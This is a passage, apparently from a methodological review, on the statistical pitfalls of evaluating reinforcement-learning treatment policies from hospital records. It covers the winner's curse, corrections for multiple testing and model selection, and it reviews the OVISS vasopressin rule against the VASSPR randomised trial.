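Policies slightly worse than current practice would pass almost as often. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate also tends to overstate its value. With a standard error of 0.032, as for importance sampling with 1,000 patients, the highest of the 20 estimates would average about 0.88, which is above the true value of the good candidate in the running example (0.86).

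Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates two versions of it: how far the winner's estimate exceeds its true value, and how far it exceeds the true value of the best option. The first matters more for deployment because the hospital will use the policy it picked.

The AI Clinician was the policy with the highest 95 per cent lower bound on its value out of 500 candidates. If all 500 had been exactly as good as the doctors, about 25 would have had bounds above the doctors' value. The bound on the patients used to choose the policy was therefore weak evidence that it was better than the doctors. The later evaluation on a second database avoids this particular problem.

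### What it costs to correct for the search

High Confidence Policy Improvement avoids the problem by testing a single candidate on records that weren't used to choose it. A hospital can instead test every candidate on the same records and divide the allowed error rate, δ, among the tests, as Thomas and colleagues did in the insulin experiment. With 20 candidates and δ = 0.05, each test has an error rate of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The overall error rate then stays at or below 0.05, whether or not the tests are independent.

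A bound can also cover a whole class of policies, so the hospital can look at all the data and then choose any policy in the class. Suppose the chart records three yes-or-no facts, which divide patients into eight kinds, and a policy uses either the doctors' dosing or the candidate's for each kind. There are 2⁸ = 256 such policies. If each policy's bound has at most a δ/256 chance of failing, all 256 bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

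The table shows how many patients the hospital needs for a lower bound of 0.82, assuming an estimate of 0.86 and a known baseline.

| Method | Hoeffding | Student's t (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| One policy, chosen without the data | 8,430 | 1,760 |
| Search on a fifth of the data, test once on the rest | 10,540 | 2,200 |
| Test 20 policies at δ/20 | 16,850 | 5,120 |
| Cover all 256 policies | 24,020 | 8,180 |

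The single test is the correction that needs the fewest patients, but if the search picks a poor candidate, the hospital has no second chance. Dividing δ among the candidates requires more patients, though the number grows slowly as candidates are added. With Hoeffding's inequality, 8,000 candidates need only twice as many patients as 20. A flexible class can contain enough policies to require far more. For example, ten yes-or-no facts about each patient give 1,024 kinds of patient and 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, and the hospital would need about 2 million patients.

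Restricting the class of policies makes safe improvements easier to find. *CSPI-MT* (Kallus, 2024) considers threshold policies, such as treating everyone whose blood pressure is below some cutoff. The method tests several cutoffs against the baseline and aims to keep the overall error rate at a preset level. It found safe improvements more often than earlier methods, especially when the safety requirement was strict or the data were noisy. Its error rate isn't exact because it relies on a large-sample approximation.

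Another idea is to estimate the winner's curse and subtract it. *Valuing Winners* warns that when a new option competes with an existing one, this correction can add too much variance to tell whether to deploy the winner. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) adds that correcting the estimate after choosing a policy doesn't help choose one that is likely to pass. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* already addresses this second problem by predicting each policy's lower bound during the search.

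### When splitting the data isn't enough

*Cross-fitting*, which means fitting a doubly robust estimator's outcome model on separate patients, doesn't help if the analyst learned the policy from the evaluation patients. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) measured this bias for policies that treat a fixed number of people. Reusing the data inflated the estimated value by 6.9 per cent on one dataset and 23.6 per cent on another. Cross-fitting the outcome model alone made the bias worse on the first dataset and hardly changed it on the second.

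If the estimate comes entirely from a model, using separate data for learning and evaluation may not remove the bias. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example, restated here in terms of drug doses. Suppose a drug's benefit rises steadily with the dose, reaches 1 at 95 per cent of the maximum dose, and then drops to zero at the maximum. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited data from randomised doses. The line predicts a benefit of 0.975 at the maximum dose, so the policy chooses that dose, where the true benefit is zero. The line is accurate on average, with a mean squared error of 0.016, because few patients got a dose in the bad range. A second analyst with data from separate patients would fit the same line and get the same wrong estimate.

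Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 American locations, with outcomes arranged so that no assignment policy could raise employment. Even so, model-based evaluation estimated gains of around 60 per cent, within the range of 22 to 75 per cent that published studies had reported from real refugee data using similar methods. The simulation doesn't show that the published gains were false. After private correspondence about the critique, one of the teams produced new estimates that don't depend on a model.

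The practice is common. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers published over ten years in *Management Science* that learned a policy from data and reported its improvement. All but two used model-based evaluation, and 35 used the same model that had produced the policy. They conclude that such methods should not be used, and recommend importance weighting or a doubly robust estimator on held-out data, which remain valid if the old decision probabilities are known.

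### Choosing settings without a simulator

A *hyperparameter* is a setting the analyst chooses before learning begins, such as SPIBB's threshold, the strength of a penalty or the size of a neural network. In ordinary prediction, the analyst tries several settings and keeps the one with the smallest error on held-out cases, where the right answers are known. Hospital records don't show what would have happened under an untried policy, so the analyst has to use off-policy evaluation, and each evaluation method has its own settings.

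Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well offline evaluation methods select policies in a sepsis simulator, where they could calculate every policy's true value. They generated 10,000 patient histories for training and 10,000 for validation, with treatments chosen at random. They then trained 96 policies with different network sizes, learning rates and training lengths, ranked them using four evaluation methods, and repeated the experiment ten times.

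Fitted Q-evaluation had the highest rank correlation with the true values, at 0.89. Weighted importance sampling scored 0.74, a learned simulator 0.66, and a weighted doubly robust estimator 0.64. Rankings based on the learner's own Q-values had correlations below 0.3, which is consistent with the stroke study, where such values badly overestimated the gains. All four evaluation methods usually placed the best policy, or one nearly as good, in their top five.

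Fitted Q-evaluation needs a separate series of model fits for each policy, so Tang and Wiens also tried a procedure that takes less computation. They used weighted importance sampling to pick the 24 most promising policies, then used fitted Q-evaluation to rank only those. The final choice was at least as good as with fitted Q-evaluation alone, except when there were very few validation patients. But they found that 24 was a good number by checking the policies' true values, which a hospital couldn't do.

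These results are five years old, and the conditions were favourable because treatment was random and the records therefore covered every action well. Fitted Q-evaluation did far worse in the 32 control tasks described earlier. The learned simulator gave almost every policy a score near zero but still ranked them fairly well. A hospital could therefore use such a ranking to choose a candidate policy but not to approve it.

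### Splitting the data repeatedly

A single division into training and validation patients adds another element of luck. If only a few recorded patients did very well, they may all land on one side. Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, proposed a procedure called Split-Select-Retrain:

1. Randomly divide the records into two halves, one for training and one for validation. Do this several times; five is usually enough.
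2. In each division, train a policy with every combination of algorithm and settings, and estimate its value on the validation half.
3. Average each combination's estimates over the divisions, and choose the combination with the highest average.
4. Retrain that combination on all the records.

The procedure selects a learning method rather than a finished policy. Nie and colleagues prove that in one constructed problem, a single split of the data has a substantial chance of selecting a much worse policy, while averaging over many splits selects the best one with probability approaching 1. The proof doesn't show how often this happens with real data.

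In a version of the sepsis simulator that hides part of the patient's state, the researchers compared up to 540 combinations using data from 1,000 patients. Using five random divisions of the patients led to a policy with an average return of 6.75, against an optimum of 7.86. Two divisions led to 2.40, and standard five-fold cross-validation, which validates on only a fifth of the patients at a time, led to −1.92. The advantage of using several divisions instead of one shrank as the dataset grew to 5,000 patients.

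The last step uses all the data, which leaves no patients for evaluating the final policy. The winning average can't replace that evaluation because it comes from policies trained on half the records and is the highest of up to 540 noisy averages. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't accurately estimate the final policy's value. A hospital that needs an accurate estimate has to set some patients' data aside before the first step.

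### Combining several estimators

An analyst who has settled on one policy can still choose among estimators. If three of them give 0.81, 0.84 and 0.88, reporting only the last is another form of selection. Nie, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *OPERA*, combine them instead:

1. Calculate every estimate V̂ᵢ from all n trajectories.
2. Draw many bootstrap samples of a smaller size n₁, and recalculate every estimate on each to get V̂ᵢ*.
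3. For each pair of estimators, compute Aᵢⱼ = (n₁/n) × average of (V̂ᵢ* − V̂ᵢ)(V̂ⱼ* − V̂ⱼ).
4. Find the weights αᵢ that add up to 1 and make Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼAᵢⱼ as small as possible.
5. Report Σ αᵢV̂ᵢ.

If two unbiased estimators have independent errors with standard errors of 0.032 and 0.014, the weights are 0.16 and 0.84, and the combination has a standard error of 0.013. Weights can be negative, so the method can cancel biases that two estimators share.

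With ideal weights, the mean squared error of OPERA's combined estimate is no higher than that of the best single estimator. The bootstrap approximates those weights well in large samples if the estimators converge on the true value and respond smoothly to changes in the data. On the sepsis simulator, OPERA had the lowest error in all four settings. In one, with 200 patients, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.245 to 0.221, but in the others the improvement was under 2 per cent. In a separate test with very little data, it did worse than methods that pick a single estimator, because it doesn't reject bad estimators outright.

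Step 3 is the weak point because it compares each estimator with itself. An estimator that is always 0.05 too high will be about 0.05 too high in every bootstrap sample, so this error hardly appears in A. When the researchers hid part of the patient's state, the true mean squared error of fitted Q-evaluation was 0.098, but the bootstrap estimate was 0.016. OPERA can therefore give a large weight to an estimator that is consistently wrong, and it doesn't supply a lower bound.

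### Bellman tournaments

Fitted Q-evaluation can give very different answers depending on the network and the number of rounds. The natural check is how well each fitted Q-function predicts the next reward plus its own next value on held-out patients, but a wrong function can score better than the correct one. Suppose a patient has an even chance of getting better or worse overnight. Patients who get better all survive the next day, and the others all die. With a reward of 1 for survival and no discounting, the correct values are 0.5 at the start, then 1 or 0. A wrong function that gives 0.5, then 0.75 or 0.25, has half the mean squared error on this check.

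The correct function has a squared error of 0.25 for the first step, because nobody can predict which of the two outcomes the patient will have, and zero for the second. The wrong function has a squared error of 0.0625 for each step. Its total error is half as large because it understates how much the two outcomes differ.

A method from October 2026 avoids this trap. van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, compare the fitted functions in pairs:

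1. Fit K candidate Q-functions for the same policy on training data, and keep separate validation data.
2. For each function Qᵢ, calculate its signed error at every validation step: e = Qᵢ(s, a) − r − γ × (the average of Qᵢ in the next state over the policy's actions).
3. For each rival Qⱼ, calculate the difference h = Qᵢ − Qⱼ at every step. Include a function that is zero everywhere as an extra rival.
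4. Compute the score |average of h × e| − ¼ × |average of h × (h − γh′)|, where h′ is the average of h in the next state over the policy's actions.
5. Give each function its highest score against any rival, and choose the function for which this is lowest.

The signed errors of the correct function average zero in every situation, so multiplying them by h still gives an average of zero. If Qᵢ is wrong and one of its rivals is correct, h equals the error in Qᵢ, and the average product is not zero. In the overnight example, the correct function scores 0 and the wrong one 0.023. The subtracted term matters when every function is somewhat wrong, because it keeps a very poor rival from greatly worsening a good function's score.

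The method needs no further model fitting. With 60 functions, it only has to compute 3,660 scores from simple averages. van der Laan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen function's error is at most

(error of the best function) + (2/κ) × (that function's average violation of the Bellman equation) + (C/κ) × √[ln(12K/δ) / (n × g)]

Here g measures how independent the validation steps are and C is a constant. Going from 10 functions to 1,000 increases the last term by only about 26 per cent at δ = 0.05. The condition κ > 0 is hard to check. It holds if the policy being evaluated also produced the records, but it may fail if a different policy produced them and the two lead to very different situations. A second version removes this condition by weighting the validation data with an estimated occupancy ratio, which the analyst chooses in another tournament.

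In tests on a simulated hopping robot, the unweighted method's choices had an average value error of 1.78, compared with 2.46 and 3.09 for two versions of an earlier tournament and 6.75 for the simple squared-error check. On the DOPE benchmark, the new and earlier tournaments had similar average errors, roughly 60 per cent of the range of policy values. Estimates with errors that large are useless for a deployment decision, however well the method chooses among the available functions.

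### A worked example: the diuretic study

Lee and colleagues combined several of these precautions in their study of diuretics. They had records of 36,570 hospital stays and proceeded as follows:

1. They set aside the 6,805 stays from 2019 for the final test.
2. They divided the other 29,765 into training and validation sets in ten random ways.
3. They learned several ways of sorting patients into between 20 and 160 states, and treated the choice among them as another setting to tune.
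4. They estimated how often doctors gave a diuretic in each state, then trained policies that avoided rare actions and poorly covered situations.
5. They scored each combination of settings by weighted importance sampling, averaged over the ten divisions, and required an effective sample size of at least 10 per cent of the validation set.
6. They retrained the best combination on all 29,765 stays, with the decision left to the doctors in any state where the choice seemed to make little difference.
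7. They evaluated the resulting policy on the 2019 stays.

The final policy used 60 states. It deferred to the doctors in 36 and recommended their more common choice in 22. In the other two, it went against that choice by always giving the diuretic, which the doctors gave about a third of the time. Its effective sample size on the 2019 stays was 3,168, far higher than in most of the studies described earlier. Without the deferral step, no policy reached the 10 per cent minimum.

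The estimated death rate fell from 6.22 to 5.70 per cent, a difference of 0.52 points (95 per cent interval −0.03 to 1.05). The interval includes zero, but the one-sided test gave p = 0.03, which would just pass a safety test at δ = 0.05. For the 2,152 stays that included one of the two disputed states, the estimated rate fell from 3.80 to 2.22 per cent (interval for the difference 0.38 to 2.75, p = 0.006). That is about 34 fewer deaths, nearly all of the estimated benefit.

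The study's abstract gives only the second result, which would still hold if δ were divided between the two analyses, while the first would not. But the study had no formal protocol or registration, so readers can't confirm that the researchers planned the second analysis in advance. The policy might also change which patients reach the disputed states, in which case the two death rates describe somewhat different groups.

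Lee and colleagues also compared simpler versions of their pipeline on the 2019 stays. With one division of the data and one definition of the states, the worst resulting policy had an estimated death rate of 7.46 per cent. This shows how much the result can depend on a single split, but the comparison favours the full pipeline, which produced only one policy and so had no worst case to report. Reusing the 2019 test set did no harm if the researchers had already finalised the full pipeline.

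Other estimators showed similar improvements, but they used the same records, so they would share any bias from unrecorded reasons for treatment. Nobody has yet tried the policy on new patients or at another hospital. The researchers call their evaluation a preliminary step towards prospective studies and say a deployable policy would need more detailed actions, such as exact doses.

### What to fix in advance and what to report

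Before opening the test data, researchers should write down the final policy, the baseline, δ and whether the test is one-sided. They should also record the estimator and its settings, the minimum effective sample size, any exclusions, and the subgroups they will examine. If they change any of these after seeing the result, they must use new test data or count the change as another test.

The report should list every candidate and its score, including the rewards, state definitions and algorithms that the researchers abandoned early. It should also give the results from every estimator they ran and the number of times they used the test set. The stroke study described earlier reported 14 reward designs, so a reader can divide 0.05 by 14 to get a threshold of 0.0036. The gain with p = 0.048 fails at that threshold, while the one with p = 0.0002 still passes. The study attributes the passing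 result to confounding, which this correction doesn't address because it accounts only for chance.

Papers that test policies in a simulator should also report how many they tested before picking one. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) found that the best method for selecting a policy depended on how many policies researchers could try live. When they could try only a few, choosing at random was sometimes competitive. A method that looks excellent when researchers can run 20 policies and keep the best may be a poor choice for a hospital that can test only one.

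## What happened when policies were tested in use

Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026, and only three tested a policy in people. So there are very few cases where a policy's estimated value can be compared with its effect on patients. The most instructive case is a rule for treating septic shock. Nobody has tried the rule itself, but a randomised trial of a similar, simpler change reported results in October 2026.

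### Three trials in patients

The three human trials covered type 2 diabetes, Parkinson's disease and incontinence after prostate surgery. In all three, success mainly means an improvement in measurements or symptoms, not survival, so researchers can learn something from a small trial.

Guangyu Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, used a learned policy to guide insulin doses for 16 patients, whose average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. This shows that a ward can use the policy and that glucose falls during treatment, but not that the policy is better than a doctor. The comparison is with the same patients' earlier readings, and supervised insulin treatment would normally lower high glucose whoever chose the doses. Sixteen patients are also too few to reveal uncommon harms.

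Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, tested policies that adjust the strength of electrical pulses from a brain implant, whereas approved devices keep the strength fixed. In four patients, the learned policies controlled symptoms about as well as fixed stimulation and used significantly less energy, which would make the battery last longer. The energy saving is convincing even with four patients, because the device measures it directly. The evidence on symptoms is weaker, because a study this small could easily miss a moderate worsening. Gao and colleagues also compared their off-policy estimates with the returns the policies achieved in use, and found that the estimates were accurate and ranked the policies well. Very few studies have been able to make this comparison in people.

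Fan and colleagues (2026) ran the trial on incontinence after prostate surgery. Researchers can measure continence in every patient within months, whereas most of the information in a survival trial comes from the minority of patients who die. The three trials therefore provide little evidence about policies for critically ill patients, the subject of most of the clinical work described so far.

### A rule for starting vasopressin

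In septic shock, blood vessels widen so much that blood pressure falls dangerously low. Doctors first give norepinephrine, which narrows the vessels. If that isn't enough, they can add vasopressin, a hormone that narrows them in a different way. Guidelines recommend vasopressin as the second drug but don't settle when to start it, and practice varies a lot. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used records in which 20 per cent of patients in one database received vasopressin, compared with nearly half in another.

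Their study, known as OVISS, learned a starting rule as follows:

1. The researchers took the records of 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals, all in septic shock and already on norepinephrine.
2. They divided up to 120 hours of each patient's treatment into one-hour steps, with 14 changing measurements at each step. A record ended early if the patient recovered from shock, left intensive care or died.
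3. At each step, the policy could either start vasopressin or not. It didn't choose a dose.
4. The reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, organ function and lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen.
5. They evaluated the learned rule on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

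The table compares the rule with what doctors did for the 10,217 outside patients. Apart from the first row, the figures are medians at the time the rule would have started vasopressin or the doctors did start it.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (μg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Organ failure score (0 to 24, higher is worse) | 9 | 7 |
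| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule would start vasopressin slightly earlier and in less severe shock, but the biggest change is that many more patients would get it. At least 5,698 of the 10,217 patients never received vasopressin in practice but would have under the rule.

The rule's estimated reward, using weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95 per cent interval 15 to 52). Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared deaths according to whether the doctors' decisions agreed with the rule. After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 0.81 times as high when the decisions agreed (interval 0.73 to 0.91). About 41 per cent of the outside patients died. If agreement caused the difference, following the rule would reduce a death rate of 40 per cent to about 35 per cent, or about one fewer death for every 20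 patients.

### Reasons for doubt before the trial

Murray and colleagues called this benefit "above expectations" and advised caution. The reduction from 40 to 35 per cent is a relative risk of 0.88. The pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs gave a relative risk of 0.95, with an interval starting at 0.87, so a benefit of this size is only just inside that interval.

Hrishee Vaidya, one of Frost's co-authors, published a more detailed critique, *OVISS*, in May 2025 on The Bottom Line, a website that reviews intensive-care research. Vaidya's most serious objection is to the reward, which gave 1 point for each hour of survival and subtracted 20 for death. Counting only those two items, a patient who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours scores 24, the same as a patient who dies in intensive care after 44 hours (44 − 20).

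The problem gets worse over a longer stay. OVISS discounted later rewards by 1 per cent an hour. At that rate, a patient who dies at the end of the 120-hour record scores about 64 points, while one who leaves after 24 hours scores 21. The reward also had items that favour recovery, such as 3 points for an improvement in organ function, so slow deaths wouldn't necessarily score best. But an advantage of 31 points can't be converted into a number of lives saved. When the researchers gave equal weights to the items other than death, they no longer found a policy that scored better than the doctors.

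The learning method could also choose, without penalty, treatments that no doctor had tried in a given situation, which is the danger that pessimistic methods try to prevent. As with the AI Clinician, the evaluation had little information about patients whose doctors disagreed with the policy. The Bottom Line points out that disagreements are probably most common in difficult cases, so the evaluation depends mainly on the easy ones. The study limited the largest weights to keep its mortality comparison stable, but doing so can introduce bias.

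Hidden confounding is another possible explanation. The records didn't include heart ultrasound results or how quickly colour returned to a patient's skin after pressure, both of which can influence a doctor's decision. They also lacked the source of the infection and the time taken to remove or drain it, which may strongly affect survival. The study's E-value was only 1.46, meaning that an unmeasured factor associated with both treatment and outcome by risk ratios of 1.46 could explain away the estimated effect. By the same formula, 1.27 would be enough to make the confidence interval include no effect. Differences of that size between patients are common in septic shock.

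Other research pointed in the same direction. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a review, describes a trial in which vasopressin seemed to improve survival among patients on lower doses of norepinephrine. In a second trial, patients started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16, and fewer of them needed dialysis. The review also cites a pooled analysis in which patients who got vasopressin within six hours had shorter hospital stays. Guidelines suggest starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of about 0.25 to 0.50, and the review concludes that these findings support the potential benefits of starting earlier.

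This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. A subgroup analysis from a trial that compared vasopressin with norepinephrine can suggest who benefits from vasopressin, but the trial didn't randomise when to start the drug. The observational studies may have the same hidden confounding as OVISS, which could explain why their results agree.

### The trial of earlier vasopressin

On 19 November 2026, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reported that a randomised trial in *JAMA* had found no benefit from earlier vasopressin, either in mortality or in other outcomes. The trial, called VASSPR, took place in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, describe its design. It compared two instructions:

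- **Lower threshold:** start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 μg/kg/min of norepinephrine.
- **Higher threshold:** start it when that dose reaches 0.4 μg/kg/min.

A computer randomly chose which instruction each hospital would use in its first month, and the hospital then switched every month. Patients' groups depended on the instruction in use when they first received a vasopressor for septic shock, even if the hospital switched the next day. Because each hospital had patients in both groups, this design removes the problem that invalidated the instrument in the stroke study, where hospitals that prescribed more of a drug also had different patients.

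The hospitals built the instruction into their ordering software. When a doctor ordered norepinephrine for septic shock, the standard set of orders included vasopressin with the current threshold, and a nurse started it when the norepinephrine dose reached that level. Doctors could still choose another threshold or leave vasopressin out, so the trial measured the effect of adopting a guideline, including the times when doctors didn't follow it. Everyone knew which instruction applied, but that is unlikely to affect whether researchers record a death correctly.

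The trial enrolled 3,959 adults between February 2024 and July 2025. Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) reports that survival, time out of hospital and other measures of recovery were similar in the two groups over 28 days. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart can't pump enough blood, was slightly more common with the earlier start. The lead researcher, Ithan Peltan, concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse before giving an expensive drug that the patient may not need.

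"No significant difference" doesn't mean the effect is zero. Peltan and colleagues had planned for about 2,050 patients, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0 to 27.6 per cent, or 5.4 percentage points. With 3,959 patients, the detectable difference would be about 3.9 percentage points, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients.

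When planning the trial, the investigators expected about 70 per cent of patients to reach the lower threshold, and 40 per cent of those to die if vasopressin started late. A benefit as large as the one in OVISS, an odds ratio of 0.81, would reduce that death rate to 35 per cent. Averaged over all patients, including those who never reached the threshold, mortality would fall by about 3.5 percentage points, and the trial would have had roughly a 70 per cent chance of detecting this. If the true relative risk were 0.95, as in the pooled trials, the chance would be only about 17 per cent. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence against a large benefit from starting early, but weak evidence against a small one.

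### Whether the trial tested the learned rule

The trial did not use the OVISS model to decide which patients received vasopressin. It began 13 months before OVISS appeared, so it could not have been designed to test the model. The table shows how the two studies differ.

| | OVISS | VASSPR |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | In septic shock and already on norepinephrine | Any adult given a vasopressor for suspected or confirmed septic shock |
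| Hospitals | 232 across the United States, 2008–2023 | 13 in Utah and Idaho, 9 of them community hospitals, 2024–2025 |
| Earlier start | Chosen each hour by the model, at a median dose of 0.20 | 0.1 for everyone |
| Later start | Chosen by doctors, at a median dose of 0.37 | 0.4 for everyone |
| What determined the timing | The doctors' own reasons | A random monthly schedule, with doctors free to deviate |
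| Main outcome | Death in hospital | Death within 28 days |

The patients are broadly similar, although the trial's looser definition probably includes some milder cases. The doses are also similar. The model's median of 0.20 and the doctors' median of 0.37 both lie between the trial's two thresholds, so the trial tested a larger difference in timing than the one between the model and the doctors. If starting earlier helped patients in general, the trial had a good chance of detecting the benefit.

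But the model recommended starting early in some patients and late in others. A quarter of its recommended starts came at a dose of 0.45 or more, above the trial's higher threshold, and another quarter came at 0.08 or less, below the lower one. Suppose an early start raised survival by 4 points in half of patients and lowered it by 4 points in the other half. The trial would find no difference between its two thresholds, but a rule that started early only in the patients who benefit would save two more patients in 100 than either threshold.

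OVISS offers some support for this reading. To check their method, Kalimouttou and colleagues evaluated a rule that started vasopressin in everyone two hours after shock began. They treated it as a false exposure, one that shouldn't appear to help, and according to The Bottom Line, checks of this kind produced no false positives. If so, OVISS and the trial both found that starting early in everyone doesn't help. The model also did better than three simple rules, but all three start vasopressin only when the illness is fairly severe or prolonged. One requires a norepinephrine dose above 0.7, almost twice the doctors' median. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the model is better than a simple early threshold.

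The trial therefore removes the simplest explanation for why the OVISS policy would work, that doctors generally start vasopressin too late, but it doesn't refute the policy. The remaining explanation is that the model can distinguish patients who need the drug early from those who can wait. That is harder to believe of a rule that would give the drug to 87 per cent of patients, and the only evidence for it is the retrospective comparison. A hospital that had adopted the rule in 2025 would have given an expensive drug to 56 more patients in every 100 and still wouldn't know whether any of them had benefited.

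Researchers could use the trial's records to test the model more directly, without enrolling new patients. They would run the model at the point in each patient's record where the dose first reached 0.1, group patients by whether it recommended starting vasopressin or waiting, and compare the two thresholds within each group. Because the trial assigned the thresholds at random, doctors' hidden reasons couldn't distort the comparison. If the model is right, the lower threshold should have reduced deaths among patients for whom it recommended starting vasopressin, but not among those for whom it recommended waiting. Each group would be smaller than the whole trial, so only a fairly large effect would be visible.

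A new trial of the model itself would need about 3,000 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 40 to 35 per cent, if doctors always followed the model's advice. If they followed a random half of its recommendations, the trial would need about 12,000 patients. Despite the objections, Vaidya favoured a clinical evaluation in which a person checks each recommendation, but suggested first updating the model with newer methods.

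### Policies for sending notifications

Technology companies often put a policy learned from old data into live use within weeks. For example, a networking or shopping app has to decide whether to send a user a notification now, later or not at all. People forget the app if it sends too few notifications and turn them off if it sends too many. Each notification affects how the user responds to the next, so the decisions are sequential, as in drug dosing.

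Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues (2022) describe a notification system at LinkedIn in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications*. They let the live system try different decisions to collect data, then trained a policy on the resulting logs. They evaluated the policy and tuned its settings with a form of importance sampling that weights states instead of whole histories. They then launched a policy for real users, and it succeeded.

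The statistical methods are much the same as those in the clinical studies. What differs is the conditions under which the company uses them.

When software makes the decisions, it can log the exact probability of each one, and if it uses only logged information, there is no hidden confounding. OVISS had to infer the probabilities of doctors' decisions from charts that left out some of what the doctors knew.

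A user opens a message within hours or ignores it, so the company can discover within days that an estimate was wrong, correct the method and try again. Feedback was slower in the vasopressin trial, which followed each patient for 28 days and whose result was published more than a year after the last enrolment.

An A/B test needs about 1.5 million users to detect a rise from 5.0 to 5.1 per cent in the share who open a message. A large service can enrol that many in a day, but the vasopressin trial took 18 months to enrol 3,959 patients, even though it included everyone eligible at 13 hospitals.

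A company can give a new policy to 1 per cent of its users and withdraw it the same afternoon. A bad policy annoys some users and loses the company some visits. A hospital can also withdraw a policy quickly, but it can't undo any deaths the policy has already caused.

These conditions change what off-policy evaluation has to achieve. The company only needs it to narrow 20 candidates to perhaps three worth testing live. If the estimate for one of the three is badly wrong, the live test will reveal the error with little harm. A hospital that can run only one trial needs estimates accurate enough to pick the right candidate, and it has worse data to base them on.

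Live tests of notifications can miss delayed harm, however. A policy that sends more messages may increase visits during a two-week test but cause people to switch off notifications a month later, and few of them will switch notifications on again. The company can detect this by keeping a small group of users on the old policy for months, but it then loses the advantage of fast feedback.

Some medical decisions share the advantages of the notification system. In the Parkinson's trial, the device recorded its own actions, the effects of a change in stimulation appeared quickly, and a doctor could restore the usual setting during the same visit. The vasopressin decision lacked two of these advantages, but the trial's design created them. Its monthly schedule gave every patient a known chance of each strategy, and its use of routine records and automatic orders made a large sample affordable.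 According to Europa Press, Intermountain Health, which runs the 13 hospitals, is already using the same infrastructure for further trials.
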